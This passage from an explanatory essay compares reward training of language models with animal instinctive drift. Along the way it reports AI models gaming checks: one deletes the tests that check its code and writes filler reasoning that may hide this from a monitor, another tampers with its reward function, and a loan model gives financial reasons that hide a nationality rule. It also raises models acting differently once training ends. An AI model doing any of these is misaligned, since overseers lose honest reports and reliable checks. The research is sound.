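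Mao and colleagues measured how the effects of correct and random rewards changed over pretraining. After 34 billion tokens, the model gained less than one point on average from either. After 3,896 billion tokens, correct rewards added an average of 79.5 points and random rewards 4.3. At the first checkpoint from the later stage, which used the selected text, random rewards added 26.8 points on average, mostly because four of the eight runs did very well. Across 12 checkpoints from this stage, however, the average effect of random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, and gains exceeded 10 points at only three.

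Mao and colleagues also trained a somewhat later checkpoint on questions made of random tokens. When the prompt contained an instruction to solve a math problem, the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5% on real problems. Without the instruction, no run scored above 23%. The model could not have learned arithmetic from nonsense questions and coin tosses, so the training probably made it better at using something it had already learned. They acknowledge that the improvement could be as superficial as producing answers more reliably.

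### Whether reward adds new abilities

These results concern rewards that carry little or no information about the answer. Researchers also disagree about whether correct rewards teach a language model anything new or only select among abilities it already has.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025), Yue and colleagues compared models before and after reward training. The trained models solved more questions when given one attempt at each, but the original models solved more when both had many attempts. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training mostly made the models choose solutions they could already produce, and that the models lost some other solutions during training.

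An example with two questions shows how this can happen. Suppose the original model solves one question 10% of the time and the other 1% of the time. Its average score on a single attempt is 5.5%. With 256 attempts, it almost certainly solves the first question and has a 92% chance of solving the second, which gives an average of 96%. After training, it solves the first question 90% of the time and never solves the second. Its average score on a single attempt rises to 45%, but with 256 attempts it averages only 50%.

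A high score over hundreds of attempts can overstate a model's ability, because a model can sometimes guess a short numerical answer after faulty reasoning. Results may also depend on how long the model is trained. Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025), in *ProRL*, trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on a wide range of tasks. They reported that it outperformed the original model even with many attempts, including on some tasks where the original had failed every time.

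The two findings may be compatible. Yue and colleagues examined only some training methods, and longer or more varied training might do more. A response too rare to appear at first may become common enough to earn reward once training has strengthened its parts, much as a dog trainer teaches an unlikely act by first rewarding easier ones. But failing every attempt doesn't prove that the original model had no chance of success. If it had a one in 10,000 chance on each attempt, it would fail 256 attempts in a row about 97% of the time.

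Wu and colleagues also found that correct rewards can work even when a model starts with very few right answers. Early in training on SynLogic, their models sometimes got every answer in a batch wrong, but Qwen2.5-7B's score eventually rose from 1.5% to 42.6%. This was a large practical improvement, whether the model gained a new ability or a rare one became reliable.

### Reversion after fine-tuning

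In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that models fine-tuned on examples of desired behavior tend to return toward their pretrained behavior when developers then train them on something else. They called this tendency elasticity.

In one set of experiments, researchers saved a model at several points during fine-tuning. Training a later version to imitate an earlier one was easier than training the earlier version to imitate the later one. In another set, they fine-tuned models on desirable examples, such as safe answers, and then on undesirable ones. The desirable behavior declined quickly at first, then more slowly as the model approached its pretrained behavior. The initial decline was faster in models that had seen more desirable examples. The effect was also stronger in larger models and in those with more pretraining.

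Ji and colleagues explained this by treating a language model as a program that compresses its training text. Pretraining uses far more text than fine-tuning, so when further training makes the model lose some of what it learned, it loses more from the smaller set. This plausibly explains why a little further training can undo a safety measure. It is less clear that the model returns toward its pretrained behavior on its own, because the second round of training pushed against the desired behavior. The experiments also used examples to imitate instead of rewards, so they show how fragile a trained behavior is once its training has ended.

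### Whether anyone has shown drift

Instinctive drift in a language model would mean that a trained behavior gave way to a pretrained one that earned less reward, even though developers kept rewarding the trained one correctly. None of the experiments described here shows this, but that is weak evidence against drift because none of them was designed to look for it.

Several of the failures resemble drift in some respects but differ from it in others. The models that Ji and colleagues studied returned toward old behavior, but only after the original training had stopped. The earliest OLMo checkpoint never acquired the rewarded behavior, so it could not drift away from it. Llama's mathematics score fell under random rewards, which did not depend on whether its answers were correct.

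In one run by Chen and colleagues, the Llama model that had trained on R1's answers received random rewards. It improved from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps and then collapsed at around step 150. The researchers had removed the cap on the size of updates, and the collapse came when the updates became extremely large. It may therefore not be a good example of a learned behavior breaking down while training continues, although it looks like one.

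Shao and colleagues found that when Qwen2.5-Math-7B was rewarded for correct answers, its use of code first rose sharply and then declined. The model was also getting better at solving problems in plain language, so it switched from one rewarded method to another without losing reward. The Brelands' pigs, by contrast, earned less food as they rooted more.

The closest case to instinctive drift may be one that Gupta and Joshi report, in which Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when the scorer reversed the rewards for 30% of the questions. Right answers still earned more on average (J = 0.4), so in theory the model should only have learned more slowly. The collapse would count as drift only if the model had first learned successfully and then returned to an earlier habit that earned less reward. Unstable training could also cause a collapse, without any influence from pretraining.

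The penalty in the first formula does not predict drift either. It can keep a rewarded behavior rare, but for a given β and a given reward it leads to one fixed compromise. Once a model has reached that compromise, the penalty does not push it further back toward the old behavior as training continues. For drift to occur, something else would have to strengthen the old behavior over time, as hunger may have done for the pigs. A verbal tic that spreads during training would show drift only if it also displaced the rewarded behavior and lowered the model's reward.

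## Accidental habits in language models trained with reward

A language model can write a correct solution that contains a pointless remark. If the scorer checks only the final answer, the reward strengthens the remark along with the calculation, just as food strengthens circling in a dog that always circles once before touching the handle. Such habits need not reduce the model's reward, so they are usually not misbehavior in the technical sense. It is hard to tell whether an odd habit is useless and whether it arose by accident.

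### How useless text earns credit

GRPO, the training method in many of the experiments with random rewards, calculates a single number for each answer and applies it to every word. Lou and colleagues (2026), in *When Implausible Tokens Get Reinforced*, point out that a successful answer can include words that were very unlikely in their context, and that these words get the same credit as the step that solved the problem. They reported that correcting the credit for such words made training more stable and gave better results than GRPO-style methods with three language models on eight benchmarks, which suggests that equal credit does some harm.

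Rewarding a correct answer strengthens everything in it, but a model trains on many answers. The update rule for a simple artificial learner applies to a phrase as it does to an action, and the phrase's probability is the share of answers that contain it. Suppose a model writes "Let me double-check" in 20% of its answers to a question. If 60% of those answers and 50% of the others are right, then 52% of all the answers are right, and the average push toward the phrase is α × 0.2 × 0.08 = 0.016α. The push is the same whether the phrase makes the model check its work or merely tends to follow a calculation that has gone well. If answers with and without the phrase are right equally often, the average push is zero, and the phrase can spread only by luck, like the rituals in the calculation for pigeons fed on a timer.

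Training may also be unable to remove a useless phrase. Once every answer to a question earns the same reward, GRPO makes no update, so the model keeps whatever it was writing at the time. *Vestigial reasoning in RL* (2025), an essay on the forum LessWrong, compares such text to vestigial organs.

A theoretical paper, *The Policy Cliff* (2025), attributes idle reasoning to the reward itself. If only the final answer counts, a model that guesses correctly and then invents a justification receives as much reward as one that works the problem out. On this view, the reward should also have depended on sound reasoning. This explains why such a reward permits idle reasoning but not why training would produce it, since the reward favors neither method. Which method the model ends up with must depend on what it tended to write when training began and on how training happened to go.

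### A program that waited in a corner

Several years earlier, Bontrager, Khalifa and colleagues (2019) had applied Skinner's word "superstition" to an artificial learner in *"Superstition" in the Network*. They trained a program to play simple video games from the screen image. In one game, the player could give points to a banker, who disappeared and later came back with a larger sum. The green banker, for example, took 3 points and gave back 5 after 30 time steps. In all five training runs, the program learned to give points to the green banker, run to a far corner and wait there until the banker came back. In some runs it always went to the top corner, and in others to the bottom one.

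Bontrager and colleagues used "superstition" to mean this waiting at a spot that had no effect on the payout. Skinner's pigeons got food whatever they did, but the program's reward depended on investing, so only its trip to the corner was accidental. The trip also lowered the program's score, because the program could have reinvested sooner by staying beside the banker.

But the trip may have been useful. It took about as long as the payment took to arrive, and Bontrager and colleagues suggest that the program predicted the payment from having reached the corner. Without such a cue, the program had trouble connecting a payment with an investment made long before. An act can therefore help the learner without affecting the outcome, and the same ambiguity arises with written reasoning.

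### The loan-approval experiment

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer. *Do models say what they learn* (Arditi et al., 2025) trained a chat model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on invented loan applications to test whether this reasoning reveals what a model has learned from reward. Each application gave the applicant's age, sex, education, job, nationality, income and expenses. The prompt told the model to judge whether the applicant would repay, but a hidden rule rewarded it for approving every Canadian and rejecting every American. The model learned the rule within about 150 training steps and followed it on 99.5% of 2,000 new applications.

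The model's explanations never gave nationality as a reason. Two of the loan applications described the same 65-year-old administrator, who spent about $1,000 a year more than he earned, and differed only in his nationality. The model approved the loan for the Canadian, dismissing the shortfall as minor, but refused it for the American, treating the same shortfall as a high risk.

*Vestigial reasoning in RL* reports Arditi's later test of whether the trained model needed to write an explanation. When Arditi forced the model to begin with its recommendation, the model followed the rule 73.6% of the time under the original prompt, which asked for reasoning, and 81.3% under a prompt that asked only for a recommendation. The essay concludes that the reasoning is vestigial, because the model can mostly do the task without it.

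The result shows that the model can often apply the rule without writing anything first. But guessing would score 50% if half of the applicants were Canadian. On that assumption, a model that applied the rule to 47% of applications and guessed at the rest would score about 73.6%, and one that applied it to 63% would score about 81.3%.

The essay attributes the drop from 99.5% to unfamiliarity, since the model had always explained itself first during training. The higher score under the modified prompt fits this, because that prompt didn't ask for an explanation the model was then unable to give. But explaining first may also have helped the model answer correctly. An experimenter could separate these possibilities by first training the model to answer unrelated questions without explaining itself, which would make the format familiar without giving the model practice at the rule.

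Arditi and colleagues had already found evidence that the explanations mattered. In 1,200 cases where the explanation did not mention nationality, they swapped the nationality in the application and kept the old explanation. In follow-up tests, they let the model rewrite or extend the explanation.

| What the model saw after the swap | Recommendations that stayed the same |
|---|---|
| The whole old explanation | About 85% |
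| The whole old explanation, with room to add more | 75% |
| The first half of the old explanation, with the rest to write | About 37% |

If the explanation had no effect on the recommendation, nearly all the recommendations should have changed with the nationality. Instead, the model usually followed the old explanation. A commenter on the post noted that many explanations end by judging whether the applicant will repay, which largely settles the recommendation.

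The experiments are compatible if the model learned two routes from nationality to recommendation, one direct and one through the tone of the explanation. When the model has to answer immediately, only the direct route is available, and it works imperfectly. When the two routes conflict, the recommendation usually follows the explanation. The financial reasons are then a false account of the decision, but their text still affects the recommendation. Another commenter predicted that with longer training the model would rely on nationality alone, but nobody has tested this.

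Better evidence for accidental strengthening comes from the other hidden rules that Arditi and colleagues tried. One approved everyone whose income exceeded their expenses, and another did the opposite. Before training, they measured whether the model was right more often when its explanation used the relevant attribute. As the update rule predicts, training tended to make explanations use the attribute more if the model had been right more often when using it, and less if it had been right less often.

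Under the reversed rule, for example, a model that considers income will usually make the wrong decision. A model that focuses on the applicant's master's degree instead is more likely to make the right one by chance, so the reward strengthens talk about degrees. This talk helps at first by keeping the model from its usual mistake, but it stops helping once the model has learned the rule. However, the changes were small, and the study relied on another language model to judge whether each explanation used the attribute. Arditi and colleagues describe the work as preliminary.

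*Vestigial reasoning in RL* offers a similar explanation for an experiment at OpenAI, in which a model could earn reward on programming tasks by deleting the tests that checked its code. When reward depended only on the outcome, the model briefly stated this plan and carried it out. When a monitor penalized any mention of the plan, the model wrote a long attempt to solve the problem before deleting the tests. The essay speculates that the attempt was left over from earlier in training, when the model would try the problem, fail and give up. But the long attempt may also have helped the model earn reward by making the deletion less obvious to the monitor.

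### Charging for length

Useless text survives partly because the reward doesn't penalize it. One commenter on the essay guessed that such text would mostly disappear if developers penalized length, and the essay acknowledges that this might work. With a small penalty per word, a correct answer earns slightly more without the pointless remark than with it. GRPO divides by the spread of rewards within a group, so even a tiny penalty has a strong effect once all the answers are right and differ only in length.

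*Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility* describes a partial test with a small model that already wrote out its reasoning. The researchers gave the model a token budget for each mathematics problem and rewarded correct answers whose length was close to the budget. After 8,000 training examples, the model used about 270 tokens when the budget was 10 and still solved 86.5% of the problems, compared with 88.8% when the budget was 500. The model could evidently cut a lot of its text with little loss of accuracy.

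Stronger pressure also removed text that the model needed. After about 30,000 examples with a budget of 50 tokens, the model used exactly 50 tokens but had mostly stopped calculating. In one problem, A ran a 200-meter race in 18 seconds and finished 7 seconds ahead of B. The model just stated that A won by 14 meters, but the correct answer is 56. In another run, the researchers lowered the budget gradually, and accuracy fell from a peak of 80% to 47%.

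These runs rewarded the model for matching a token budget, so they do not test a simple length penalty. When the budget was 500 tokens, the model sometimes invented a second problem to pad its answer, which shows that the reward was a faulty proxy. *Vestigial reasoning in RL* also warns that a length penalty could teach a model to compress its reasoning into a form people can't read. The researchers hoped to produce such reasoning so they could study it, but found no good examples.

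### Nonsense in the reasoning

The same project did produce strange text by another method. During training, the researchers raised the temperature, which makes a model choose unlikely words more often, and in one setup they also added a bonus for varied wording. A small model trained this way on grade-school mathematics began to scatter code fragments and foreign characters through its reasoning, while its accuracy stayed the same or improved. In one answer, it correctly subtracted a $240 trade-in from the price of an $800 phone and divided the rest by weekly earnings of $80, with gibberish between the steps.

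The bonus rewarded unlikely words directly, so a second setup is better evidence of an accidental habit. The researchers trained a model at high temperature without the bonus, and it still produced some nonsense after they lowered the temperature. It usually worked around the nonsense and answered correctly.

In the setup with the bonus, many of the same odd words, such as "Schedulers" and "Illuminate", appeared in independent training runs. Purely random selection from a huge vocabulary should have produced different words in different runs. The shared words may have been relatively likely in the original model, just as pigeons with the same prior repertoire tend to end up with similar rituals. The researchers suggested measuring how likely the words were before training but did not report doing so.

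They judged the nonsense useless by reading it, and this judgment is plausible because the calculations around it are complete and legible. A stronger test would be to delete the nonsense and see whether the model still gets the right answer, because text that looks meaningless can still help the model reach the answer.

Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, deliberately trained a model to write its reasoning in a code that replaced numbers and important words according to a fixed list. When another model reworded the coded text, the first model became less likely to reach its answer, so it was relying on the exact wording. Liu and colleagues also cite an experiment by Pfau and others in which models learned to write meaningless dots in place of reasoning and performed as well as before. The dots may help because each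 one gives the network another round of computation.

Liu and colleagues trained their models to imitate examples, without using reward. Their results show that a model can use strange text, but not that ordinary reward training produces such text.

### Tests for idle reasoning

Liu and colleagues created these models to check three measures of what written reasoning does. Necessity compares how likely the model is to give its answer with and without the reasoning. The other two measures compare the original reasoning with a reworded version or with reasoning about an unrelated problem. If p is the probability of the answer with the original reasoning and q the probability without any, then

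necessity = (ln p − ln q) / −(ln p + ln q)

A score near 1 means the answer depends heavily on the reasoning, and a score near 0 means it hardly does. If removing the reasoning lowers the answer's probability from 0.9 to 0.1, the score is 0.91. But the score can also be high when the probability barely changes. If it falls from 0.99 to 0.95, the score is still 0.67.

Each measure detected the kind of faulty reasoning it was designed to find, although the sign of coded reasoning sometimes faded as training continued. Liu and colleagues warn that removing the reasoning may also put a model in an unfamiliar situation and make the reasoning look more necessary than it is. The same uncertainty affects the drop in the loan experiment.

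In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) looked for the point in a text where the reasoning stops mattering. They trained small programs called probes to predict a model's final answer from its internal activity. On questions that mostly test recall, the probes could predict the answer well before a second model could infer it from the written text. On difficult science questions, DeepSeek-R1's answer became predictable from its internal activity and its written reasoning at about the same pace. Stopping the models as soon as a probe was confident cut the text by up to 80% on the recall questions and 30% on the science questions, with similar accuracy.

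Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, cut off a model's reasoning after each sentence, forced it to answer, and recorded its confidence. Confidence often jumped at a single sentence and then stayed high. The jump came after 13 to 23% of the text in Google's Gemma model and after 43 to 68% in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. The reasoning after the jump often included doubts and rechecks, but the answer seldom changed.

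To test whether the later text mattered, they changed some of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning on contest problems.

| Share of numbers changed | Answer unchanged, numbers before the jump | Answer unchanged, numbers after the jump |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The earlier text clearly matters more, but changing half of the later numbers altered the answer in 28% of runs, so the model still used the later text. Scalena and colleagues also left out problems that the model could answer correctly without any reasoning. On those problems, even more of the text might have had no effect on the answer.

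Another difficulty with cutting reasoning short is that models sometimes keep reasoning in the answer after an experimenter inserts the marker that should end it, as Koh, Choi and colleagues (2026) found in *‹/think› Doesn't Stop Reasoning*. The more reasoning the experimenter cuts, the more tends to reappear. This matters less when the experimenter takes the very next word as the answer, but it can make early stopping appear to save more text than it does.

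Text that doesn't help a model answer one question is not necessarily an accidental habit. Rechecking may catch enough errors on hard problems to be rewarded there, and the model may then also recheck easy answers that don't need it. To show that the habit is accidental, researchers would have to follow it through training and find that it grew without improving the answers. Boppana, Scalena and their colleagues studied models whose training had already finished, so they did not observe how the habit developed.

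### The goblins

The best-documented verbal habit in a released product is the tendency of OpenAI's models to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (29 April 2026) describes how the habit arose. After the company launched GPT-5.1, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%. A larger increase followed with GPT-5.4. Gizmodo's *The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us* reports that some users complained of seeing the word in "almost every conversation".

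OpenAI traced the habit to a personality setting called Nerdy, which included an instruction to be playful. Nerdy responses made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but contained 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, so an average Nerdy response had about 78 times as many mentions as an average response without the setting. The instruction to be playful explains part of the difference, but OpenAI also found a cause in training. It compared answers to the same problems with and without the creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets it examined, the reward for the Nerdy personality tended to be higher for answers with the words, though OpenAI did not publish how much higher.

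The habit therefore began as a faulty proxy. OpenAI wanted a playful style, but the reward was higher for responses with creature words, so the model learned to use them. The habit did not begin as a superstition, and it was not instinctive drift, because the words did increase the reward.

The words then spread beyond the setting in which the reward had made them common. OpenAI applied the personality reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but use of the words without those instructions rose by nearly the same proportion during training. The same network produces both kinds of response, so training on one can change the other.

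OpenAI also reused some of the models' outputs as examples for later models to imitate. A model trained on such examples learns the creature words in them, whether or not any reward favors those words. If a developer trained a new model on a representative sample of all ChatGPT responses but left out the personality instructions, the new model would mention goblins about three times as often as the old one did without the Nerdy setting. This is because, based on the published figures, two thirds of the mentions of goblins in the sample would come from Nerdy responses. The example is only an illustration, because OpenAI did not describe how it chose the outputs it reused.

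OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favored creature words, and filtered those words from its training data. But GPT-5.5 had already begun training. It never had a Nerdy setting, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did outside that setting. OpenAI found many examples of the words in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data and added an instruction to Codex, its coding tool, to suppress them. The habit was at least partly left over from the earlier reward, though someone who knew only GPT-5.5 might have thought it was purely accidental.

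This explanation comes from OpenAI, which trained the models. Gizmodo's report supports the claim that users noticed the habit, but it relies on OpenAI for the cause. The concentration of goblins in one setting and the bias in that setting's reward make the explanation plausible. OpenAI did not report training the same model with and without the personality reward, so its figures can't show how much of the increase that reward caused.

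## How far the comparison between animals and artificial learners holds

None of the experiments on language models described so far shows instinctive drift, so anyone who expects it has to argue from animals. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

- In animals, the prior repertoire has sometimes prevailed over a correct contingency.
- Language models also have a strong prior repertoire when reward training begins.
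- A correct reward may therefore fail to produce the behavior a developer intended.

### What the argument leaves out

The premise about animals is sound if it claims only that instinct sometimes overrides reward. The pigs that Breland and Breland trained kept rooting at their coins while they went short of food, and nine of ten pigeons kept pecking a key even though each peck canceled a meal. But the Brelands chose their cases from their failures, and the pigeons' omission schedule was designed to set instinct against reward, so we can't infer from either how often the two conflict in ordinary training.

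The premise about language models is ambiguous, because a "strong" habit can be one that is common or one that is hard to change, and a common habit may be easy to change. The animal evidence is about habits that were hard to change, such as the pigeons' pecking, which persisted despite the loss of food. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's habit of writing code was strong only in the sense that it was common, and it eventually declined under a correct reward.

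The conclusion can also be read in two ways. If it means only that a model may fail to learn from a correct reward, experiments on models have already confirmed it, since the earliest OLMo checkpoint gained almost nothing from correct rewards. If it means that a model may drift away from rewarded behavior as the pigs did, the argument also needs the premise that language models have a counterpart to whatever made instinct resist reward in animals.

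The most likely cause of misbehavior in animals is Pavlovian. Staddon and Simmelhag pointed out that the Brelands' animals began to show food-related behavior before the food appeared, in response to things that had previously meant nothing to them. *Disentangling the Roles of Approach, Activation and Valence* (Huys, Cools and colleagues, 2011) describes such responses as hard-wired and able to help or hinder the actions the situation calls for. A language model with habits from pretraining does not necessarily have anything like these responses.

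### Reward as a reinforcement schedule

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher who writes online as TurnTrout, views reward much as an animal trainer does. In his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, he argued that reward makes certain actions more likely in certain situations rather than giving the learner a goal, and that designers should therefore choose it as a reinforcement schedule. He cited reward shaping as the clearest case of engineers already doing this.

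In one of Turner's examples, a person goes out for pizza with friends. The taste of the first bite triggers reward, which strengthens the thoughts that led there, such as "the pizza shop is nearby". Thoughts about reward itself grow stronger only if the person was having them. In another example, somebody presses a reward button whenever a robot puts trash in a can. This strengthens the robot's tendency to recognize trash and pick it up. If the robot later works out what the button does, it still has never acted in order to get the button pressed, so Turner saw no reason for it to seize the button.

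Turner limited the argument to methods, such as GRPO, that adjust a policy directly from reward without learning a model of the world to plan with. He also answered the objection that training selects for whatever gets the most reward. He wrote that evolution selected for reproductive success but did not produce creatures that pursue it above all else. And if a program earns reward only for reaching a goal that is also the only red object, training selects for reaching red objects as much as for reaching the goal.

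This view supports the idea that a learner's existing behavior shapes what reward can teach it. Turner thinks learning is easier when it builds on concepts the learner already has. For example, an animal that runs from wolves can learn from one frightening bear to run from large furry animals in general. But his view does not by itself predict instinctive drift. If reward strengthens what leads to it, a pig that ate sooner when it carried its coin straight to the bank should have rooted less over time, so something else must have kept the rooting going.

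In 2025 Turner withdrew part of his case. He had argued that a program early in training would have no more reason to think about reward than a robot tidying a blue room would have for thinking about the color of the walls. He wrote that he had not understood that pretraining would make such thoughts possible from the start. A language model can already write about reward when reward training begins, so training can strengthen reasoning aimed at getting reward. This correction gives the learner's prior repertoire a larger role than his original essay did.

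### The case that learners pursue reward

Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, objected in a comment on *Reward is not the optimization target* that a system that understands the world well would usually get more reward by choosing actions it expects to be rewarded than by trying to complete the task. Training should therefore favor systems that aim at reward.

Suppose a simple artificial learner can try either to answer correctly or to please its rater, and the rater prefers a confident wrong answer on 5% of questions. Trying to be correct gets an average reward of 0.95, and trying to please gets 1. The update rule therefore pushes the learner toward pleasing the rater, as Christiano would expect, but the push is very weak if the learner seldom tries to please, which was Turner's point.

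Steve Byrnes, who also works on AI safety, suggested in the same discussion that a learner might come to pursue the task while task and reward still coincide, and then avoid situations that would change that goal. He thought Turner should claim only that a trained agent won't necessarily pursue reward. Lukas Finnveden replied that Byrnes's scenario was less plausible if reward and task always differ slightly, because a model trained on human ratings could almost always do a little better by working out what the rater would like.

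Christiano also considered people weak evidence about artificial learners, because much more goes on in a human brain than a search for reward. He doubted, for example, that learning from reward alone explains the fear of death or the desire for one's children to succeed. The same objection applies to pigs and pigeons. The Brelands' failures came from the animals' instincts, and the influences on a language model's behavior besides reward learning are different.

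In *Reward is enough* (2021), Silver, Singh and colleagues proposed that intelligence and its associated abilities serve to maximize reward. For instance, a squirrel that minimizes hunger in the wild needs to recognize good nuts, remember where it put them and mislead thieves. The researchers conjectured that a powerful program learning by trial and error in a rich enough environment would develop such abilities too.

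The misbehaving animals do not refute this hypothesis. Silver and colleagues accept that some knowledge must be innate, because a newborn gazelle has no time to learn to run from a lion. They add that the balance shifts from innate to learned knowledge in richer environments and longer lives, and that learning can fail in artificially constructed environments. The omission schedule may be one of these. They predict that an agent will eventually develop whatever its environment repeatedly demands, but this applies only to an agent that can keep adjusting its behavior to increase its reward. Most of the pigeons in the original omission experiment could do so only in part. The argument from animals gives reason to doubt that language models can do so fully.

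Glukhov (2022) replied in *Reward is not enough* that the hypothesis largely restates Skinner's radical behaviorism. Silver and colleagues had distinguished the two by saying that their agents can use internal states, but Glukhov pointed out that Skinner never denied such states. He also argued that a kitchen robot rewarded for cleanliness might get rid of the utensils, the pets and the children, so a designer has to supply constraints from outside. This is a good objection to relying on a simple reward, but the robot would fail because its reward is a faulty proxy, not because of drift.

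### What reward hacking shows

Some critics argue that people and today's language models do pursue reward, and that Turner's argument applies only to a narrow and mostly outdated class of programs. They point to reward hacking, in which models exploit flaws in how developers score them. In a later reply, Turner wrote that "reward hacking" covers two different behaviors. In specification gaming, a model finds an unintended way to score well, such as writing the expected test results into its code instead of solving the problem. In reward optimization, it tries to raise the reward signal for its own sake, such as by altering the program that calculates the reward.

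Turner says nearly everything observed so far is specification gaming. He cites an experiment in which Anthropic gradually led its Claude model toward changing its own reward function. By his account, the model did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials. His examples come from models from 2025 or earlier, so they are weak evidence about newer ones.

The experiment is evidence against one kind of reward-seeking, but a model can also pursue reward without tampering with it. Turner acknowledges that no experiment has reliably tested for this, because different motives can produce the same behavior. A model that writes "to get higher reward, I should do this" may be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, or imitating what people have written about AI. It may also be pursuing reward as a means to something else, or for its own sake. Specification gaming doesn't show that a model is pursuing reward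 either, since a learner that merely repeats what was rewarded before would also do it.

Tampering would not stay rare if training rewarded it, even if it started at a rate of 8 in 33,000. At that rate, an update that covers 2,048 answers would include at least one case of tampering about 39% of the time, and reward could then strengthen the behavior.

Turner now thinks reward optimization is more likely than he did in 2022. Models already have a concept of reward when reward training begins, and developers could probably deliberately train them to prioritize it. Pretraining text also contains the stereotype that clever AI systems always pursue reward, and a model might come to imitate it. He still predicts that ordinary reward training won't produce a reward optimizer on its own.

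### Inherited instincts and pretrained weights

Training can hold back or redirect an animal's instinct, as when pigeons moved their pecks to a harmless key, but it doesn't change the genes behind the instinct. In an artificial learner, reward training changes the same weights that pretraining set. This counts against the argument from animals, because reward could remove a habit in a way that an animal trainer can't.

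*Of Mice and Machines* (Han, Espinosa and colleagues, 2025) compared mice with a reinforcement-learning program on one task. Eight thirsty mice had to cross an arena to reach water while a robot chased them and blew air at them, and the program faced a simulated version. The mice succeeded on 86% of runs and the program on about 80%, but the mice kept close to the walls on about 70% of their runs, which the program never did. Mice avoided the robot after one blast of air, while the program usually needed several.

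When Han and colleagues made the penalty for getting caught 200 times larger and penalized uncertain situations, the program became more cautious. It still cut through the middle once it had learned when that was safe, whereas the mice kept following the walls however well they knew the task. Han and colleagues attribute this to innate tendencies. The penalty may also have been too small to match the mice's dislike of the air, in which case the two learners were partly responding to different rewards. Nobody showed that the mice got less water by following the walls, so this may not have been misbehavior.

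Reward can move a language model away from its pretrained habits. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) describes models whose written reasoning becomes ungrammatical and sometimes illegible when only the final answer earns reward. These models moved away from the human language they had learned in pretraining, so language drift runs in the opposite direction from the pigs' instinctive drift, which was a return to natural behavior. However, the reward put no direct pressure on the wording of the reasoning, so this does not show that reward could overcome a habit that resisted it.

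Two facts about language models make the difference smaller. Ji and colleagues found that fine-tuned models tend to revert toward their pretrained behavior when later training conflicts with what they had learned. Developers also often deliberately preserve old behavior by penalizing a model for moving away from its pretrained policy.

### Separate systems and shared networks

According to Dayan and Seymour, evolution fixed an animal's Pavlovian responses in advance, so losing food does not retrain them the way it retrains an arbitrary action. Language models have no known equivalent of these fixed responses. When an answer receives less than the average reward, the update can change every trainable weight that helped produce the answer.

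The update rule for a simple artificial learner makes any response that reduces the learner's reward less likely on average, however common the response was at first. This is the strongest reason to doubt that drift will carry over from animals to language models. For it to occur, something outside this rule would have to make the old behavior more likely again. Training on other tasks might do this, as might a second training objective or very noisy updates.

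When tasks share a network, a reward on one task can affect behavior on another. For example, references to goblins in OpenAI's models spread beyond the personality setting whose reward had favored them. If developers rewarded a habit on one task and its absence on another, the first reward could keep reviving the habit on the second. This would look like drift to anyone who watched only the second task, but the habit would come from the first task's reward, not from pretraining.

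### The number of trials

The Brelands' pigs practiced for weeks or months. A single update to a language model can use 2,048 answers, and training may involve hundreds or thousands of updates. If a habit persists only because the learner has rarely tried anything better, this much practice should help remove it.

The pigs got worse with practice. If a language model had something like a Pavlovian tendency that grew as the model learned to predict reward, more training would make the unwanted behavior worse. The number of trials therefore counts against the comparison only if reward can weaken the habit.

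### Knowing about the training

Unlike a pigeon in an experiment, a language model may be able to recognize that it is being trained with reward, because its pretraining text may describe the process in detail. If a model complied during training and behaved differently afterward, this could make a correct reward less effective in a way that has no parallel in animals. Someone who saw only the later behavior might mistake it for drift. A model could also use the same information to pursue reward more effectively.

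However, what a model can write doesn't reliably predict what it will do. Han and colleagues also gave the mouse's task to ChatGPT-4. It wrote that it was moving cautiously and was alert to a predator it couldn't see, then entered the arena as recklessly as the reinforcement-learning program. They ran only a few trials, and ChatGPT-4 is now an old model. Still, its pretraining had taught it to describe caution but not to act cautiously, so we shouldn't expect to learn a model's prior repertoire just by reading the text it was trained on.

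### The same experiment on dogs and language models

Schulz (2026), in *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity*, tested the comparison more directly by repeating a classic animal experiment on copies of a small language model. In the original, pairs of dogs received the same electric shocks, but only one dog in each pair could end them, by pressing a panel. A day later, the dogs could escape shocks by jumping a barrier. Those that had controlled the earlier shocks learned to do this as well as dogs that had received none. Most of the dogs that couldn't end the earlier shocks didn't learn to escape, a result known as learned helplessness. The dog experiment has a weakness, because the two dogs in a pair are different individuals and the timing of the shocks always suits the one with the working panel better.

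Schulz had pairs of identical copies of a model play a game in which they answered A or B twice. One copy earned reward mostly for answering B and then A, while the other got the same rewards regardless of its answers. When both then trained on a new task, the copy that had controlled its rewards improved faster in all eight pairs, by about 4 percentage points on average. The copies in each pair had practiced different answers by then, so Schulz trained 16 more pairs on identical answers with equal numbers of rewards. Only one copy in each pair had rewards that depended on the answers, and that copy again learned a new task faster in every pair, by 8.7 points on average.

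The results resemble those from the dogs, but the dogs without control did worse than dogs that had received no shocks, while the copies without control learned about as fast as copies trained without any rewards. Having control therefore helped the copies, but lacking it did not harm them as it had harmed the dogs. Schulz also notes that the current explanation for the dogs involves their response to stress, which the copies cannot have. Similar results in an animal and a language model can therefore have different causes, and if a language model lapsed into an old habit, that alone would not show that it failed for the same reason as the pigs.

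### Predictions that would tell the views apart

One test is whether a larger reward makes the intruding behavior worse. In the model of the omission schedule by Dayan and colleagues, multiplying the reward by R also multiplies the built-in push to peck, because the push grows with the food the bird expects. The difference between the strengths of withholding and pecking becomes

R × [(1 − ω) − ωp]

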